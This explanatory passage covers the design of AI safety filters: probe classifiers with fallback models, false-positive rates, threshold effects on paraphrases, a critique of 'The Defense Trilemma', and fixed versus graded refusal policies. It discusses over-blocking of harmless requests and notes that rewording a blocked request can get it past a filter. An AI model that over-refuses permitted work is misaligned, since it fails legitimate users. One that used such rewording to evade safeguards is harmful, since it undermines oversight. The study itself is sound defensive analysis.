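Developers can also put the threshold outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, while the general public gets Fable 5.1, which has extra filters for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity filter has two stages. First, a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe alone uses some extra computation but doesn't block the conversation, so the probe's threshold can be low.

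On most interfaces, a request that the filter blocks goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the API simply blocked these requests by default, but developers could choose to send them to a fallback model instead.

With a fallback, the threshold switches cleanly between two models rather than between refusing and complying. Above the threshold, Opus 4.8 handles the request, and its probability of refusal varies as smoothly as Fable's and may be low. A definite choice of model is still enough for the developer's aim, which is to limit how capable the help is.

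Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. By September, Anthropic listed its biology filter among those with the lowest false-positive rates. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% less than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own early tests. It also mentions an independent evaluation in which a request for a plan to make an application more secure still went to Opus 4.8.

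These are relative changes, so a user can't tell from them how often the filter blocks harmless requests. An 85% cut would reduce a false-positive rate of 20% to 3%, and a rate of 2% to 0.3%.

Anthropic has published absolute rates for a different system. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so errors that both systems make could go uncounted.

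Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the flagging system only marks conversations for review and does not block them. The difference matters when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million conversations the system would correctly flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers can start with the highest-priority flags, but a filter with the same threshold would block about 13 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

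### Paraphrases near the threshold

A filter with a fixed score and threshold treats the same text the same way every time, apart from rounding errors. But two wordings of the same request can get slightly different scores and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose "How do people open my kind of padlock?" scores 0.49 and "How do people open a padlock?" scores 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter passes the first and blocks the second.

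Suppose a request's meaning has hazard m, and the scores of its paraphrases are normally distributed around m with a standard deviation of 0.05. The filter then blocks a share q = Φ((m − 0.5)/0.05) of the wordings, and two randomly chosen wordings get opposite treatment with probability 2q(1 − q).

| Hazard m | Wordings the filter blocks | Chance of opposite treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
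| 0.40 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.45 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 97.7% | 4.4% |

The switch is perfectly sharp as a function of the text, but as a function of the meaning it goes from 1% to 99% over a band 0.23 wide, about the same as a logistic curve with k = 40. The randomness now comes from the user's choice of words instead of the sampling of the reply. A user whose request the filter blocks gains nothing by sending it again, but may get through by rewording it.

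Moving the threshold moves this band without narrowing it. At θ = 0.35, the filter blocks 99.9% of wordings at m = 0.5, but also 16% at m = 0.3. Anthropic makes this trade deliberately. Its biology filter blocks a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless, and Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. The inconsistent treatment then falls mostly on harmless requests. Letting one of these through by mistake does little damage, though wrongly blocking one annoys a legitimate user. Narrowing the band requires a classifier that responds less to wording and more to meaning.

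### The Defense Trilemma

A filter can also rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. *The Defense Trilemma* proves a limit on continuous filters of this kind. Let X be the space of prompts and f(x) a continuous score for the harmfulness of the model's response to x. A prompt is safe if f(x) < τ and unsafe if f(x) > τ, and we assume both kinds exist. The filter D either rewrites a prompt or leaves it unchanged.

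By the theorem, if X is connected, and D is continuous and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, then some prompt z has f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. The filter therefore cannot make every output strictly safe. The proof for a space with distances, such as the space of embedding vectors, goes as follows.

1. The set S of safe prompts is open, because f is continuous. A small enough change to a safe prompt leaves its score below τ.
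2. S is neither empty nor the whole of X. Since X is connected, the prompts outside S cannot also form an open set. So there is a prompt z outside S with safe prompts x₁, x₂, … that come as close to it as we like.
3. Each f(xₙ) is below τ, so by continuity f(z) is at most τ. But z is not safe, so f(z) is at least τ. Hence f(z) = τ.
4. The filter leaves each xₙ unchanged, so D(xₙ) = xₙ. As the xₙ approach z, the left side approaches D(z) and the right side approaches z. Hence D(z) = z, and the filtered prompt still scores τ.

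All three assumptions are necessary. Let X be the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A filter that leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and sends everything else to 0 makes every output safe, but it jumps at 0.5. A filter that replaces every prompt with the same safe one is continuous but useless, because it changes safe prompts too. If 0 and 1 are the only prompts, a filter that sends both to 0 satisfies the other conditions, but the prompt space has a gap.

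If f and D have Lipschitz constants L and K, the filter also has little effect near z:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK‖x − z‖.

With L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt 0.01 away from z ends up at most 0.02 below the limit. A further theorem shows that a whole region stays above the limit if harm rises steeply enough from z.

The paper's experiments add little support for that further theorem. One experiment scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of prompt types and found 66 of 82 cells unsafe (above the limit). For a filter that changes nothing, the theorem correctly predicted that all 66 would stay unsafe, but this is true by definition. For a smooth filter that moved the prompts, it predicted three unsafe cells. Those three were unsafe afterwards, but so were 65 others, because the filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have reduced harm fastest. Discontinuous filters did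 much better, and one that could move a prompt by up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells.

The main theorem is correct, but its assumptions exclude most real safeguards. Real prompts are discrete, so z may not correspond to any text. *The Defense Trilemma* answers that any finite set of scored prompts fits some continuous f on a connected space. That is true, but z may still be one of the points added to connect the space rather than a real prompt. A classifier with a threshold is discontinuous, and the paper explicitly excludes such classifiers, along with safety training, filters on the model's output and human review.

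The prompt z may also not matter. Its response scores exactly τ, so if the developer sets τ low enough that a response with that score is harmless, the theorem is, in the paper's words, "true but harmless". GPT-5 mini's responses never scored above 0.5, so at τ = 0.5 it had no unsafe prompts and the theorem did not apply.

A discrete version of the argument doesn't need continuity, so it applies to real text. Suppose a filter D on a finite set of prompts leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe. If u is an unsafe prompt, its replacement D(u) is safe, so the filter leaves D(u) unchanged and D(D(u)) = D(u). The filter therefore turns two different prompts, u and D(u), into the same text. It follows that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never merges two prompts cannot make any unsafe prompt safe.

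This version shows that complete safety requires discarding information, but it doesn't show that complete safety is impossible. The loss may be minor, since such a filter is meant to replace dangerous requests with harmless ones. However, the model behind the filter cannot determine whether a prompt was originally dangerous, so any system that logs or investigates misuse has to read the prompt before the filter changes it.

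### Fixed rules or graded judgement

A threshold produces a definite outcome, but developers still have to decide what the score should measure. One option is to use a fixed list, such as Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block, mainly because they help attackers far more than defenders. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and assigns each a different response, such as allowing, monitoring or blocking.

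With a fixed rule, users can find out in advance what a model will not do, and auditors can check decisions against the rule's text. Developers can also revise the text when it proves too strict, as Anthropic did before it retrained the biology classifier. But a simple rule also blocks some people it isn't meant for. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where the work more often serves attackers. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for looking in compiled programs.

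The security company Irregular proposed a more graded approach in 2026. In the opening example of Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, two prompts ask for identical technical actions but state different intentions. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. A malicious user can easily claim a good purpose, so Irregular wants refusals to depend on the technical content. Its experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on five parameters:

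- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could follow if the user meant harm
- how much technical expertise the response would contain
- how much it would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A policy then turns the ratings into a decision. Irregular's most restrictive example policy allows a request only if the risk is low and the benefit to defenders is at least moderate. The experts rated both example prompts as moderate risk and limited benefit, so this policy refuses them, whatever the user claims. It accepts only 54 of the 243 possible combinations of ratings, and Irregular warns that it would block many useful defensive requests.

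This proposal combines graded judgement with a fixed rule. An auditor can see which rating led to a refusal, and a developer can change the policy without rating the requests again. But a small change of wording can still move a borderline request from low to moderate risk, or back. Five parameters with three levels each have ten such borders, although a given policy may use only some of them. Experts currently assign the ratings, and Irregular says practical use would need automatic classifiers, which would bring back the problem of paraphrases. The method also rates each prompt in isolation, so it can miss a harmful task that a user spreads over several messages.

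Ignoring what users claim also means ignoring honest users who have a good reason to ask. Verifying users can solve part of this problem. Anthropic offers three levels of access for cybersecurity work, each with different blocks, so a security team and an anonymous user can get different responses to the same prompt. The threshold then depends on evidence about the user, which is harder to fake than a claim in the prompt.

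The case for a fixed rule is strongest where one mistake could cause severe harm and few people have a legitimate need for the information. There, predictability is worth blocking some harmless requests. For the lock question at x = 0.5, by contrast, the possible harm is small, and a partial answer of the kind that safe-completion training rewards is more useful than either outcome of a yes-or-no filter. A developer can use a filter for the few most dangerous subjects and graded judgement for everything else. Even then, the rule is only as predictable as the classifier that applies it, and that classifier is itself a smooth learned function with a threshold at the end.
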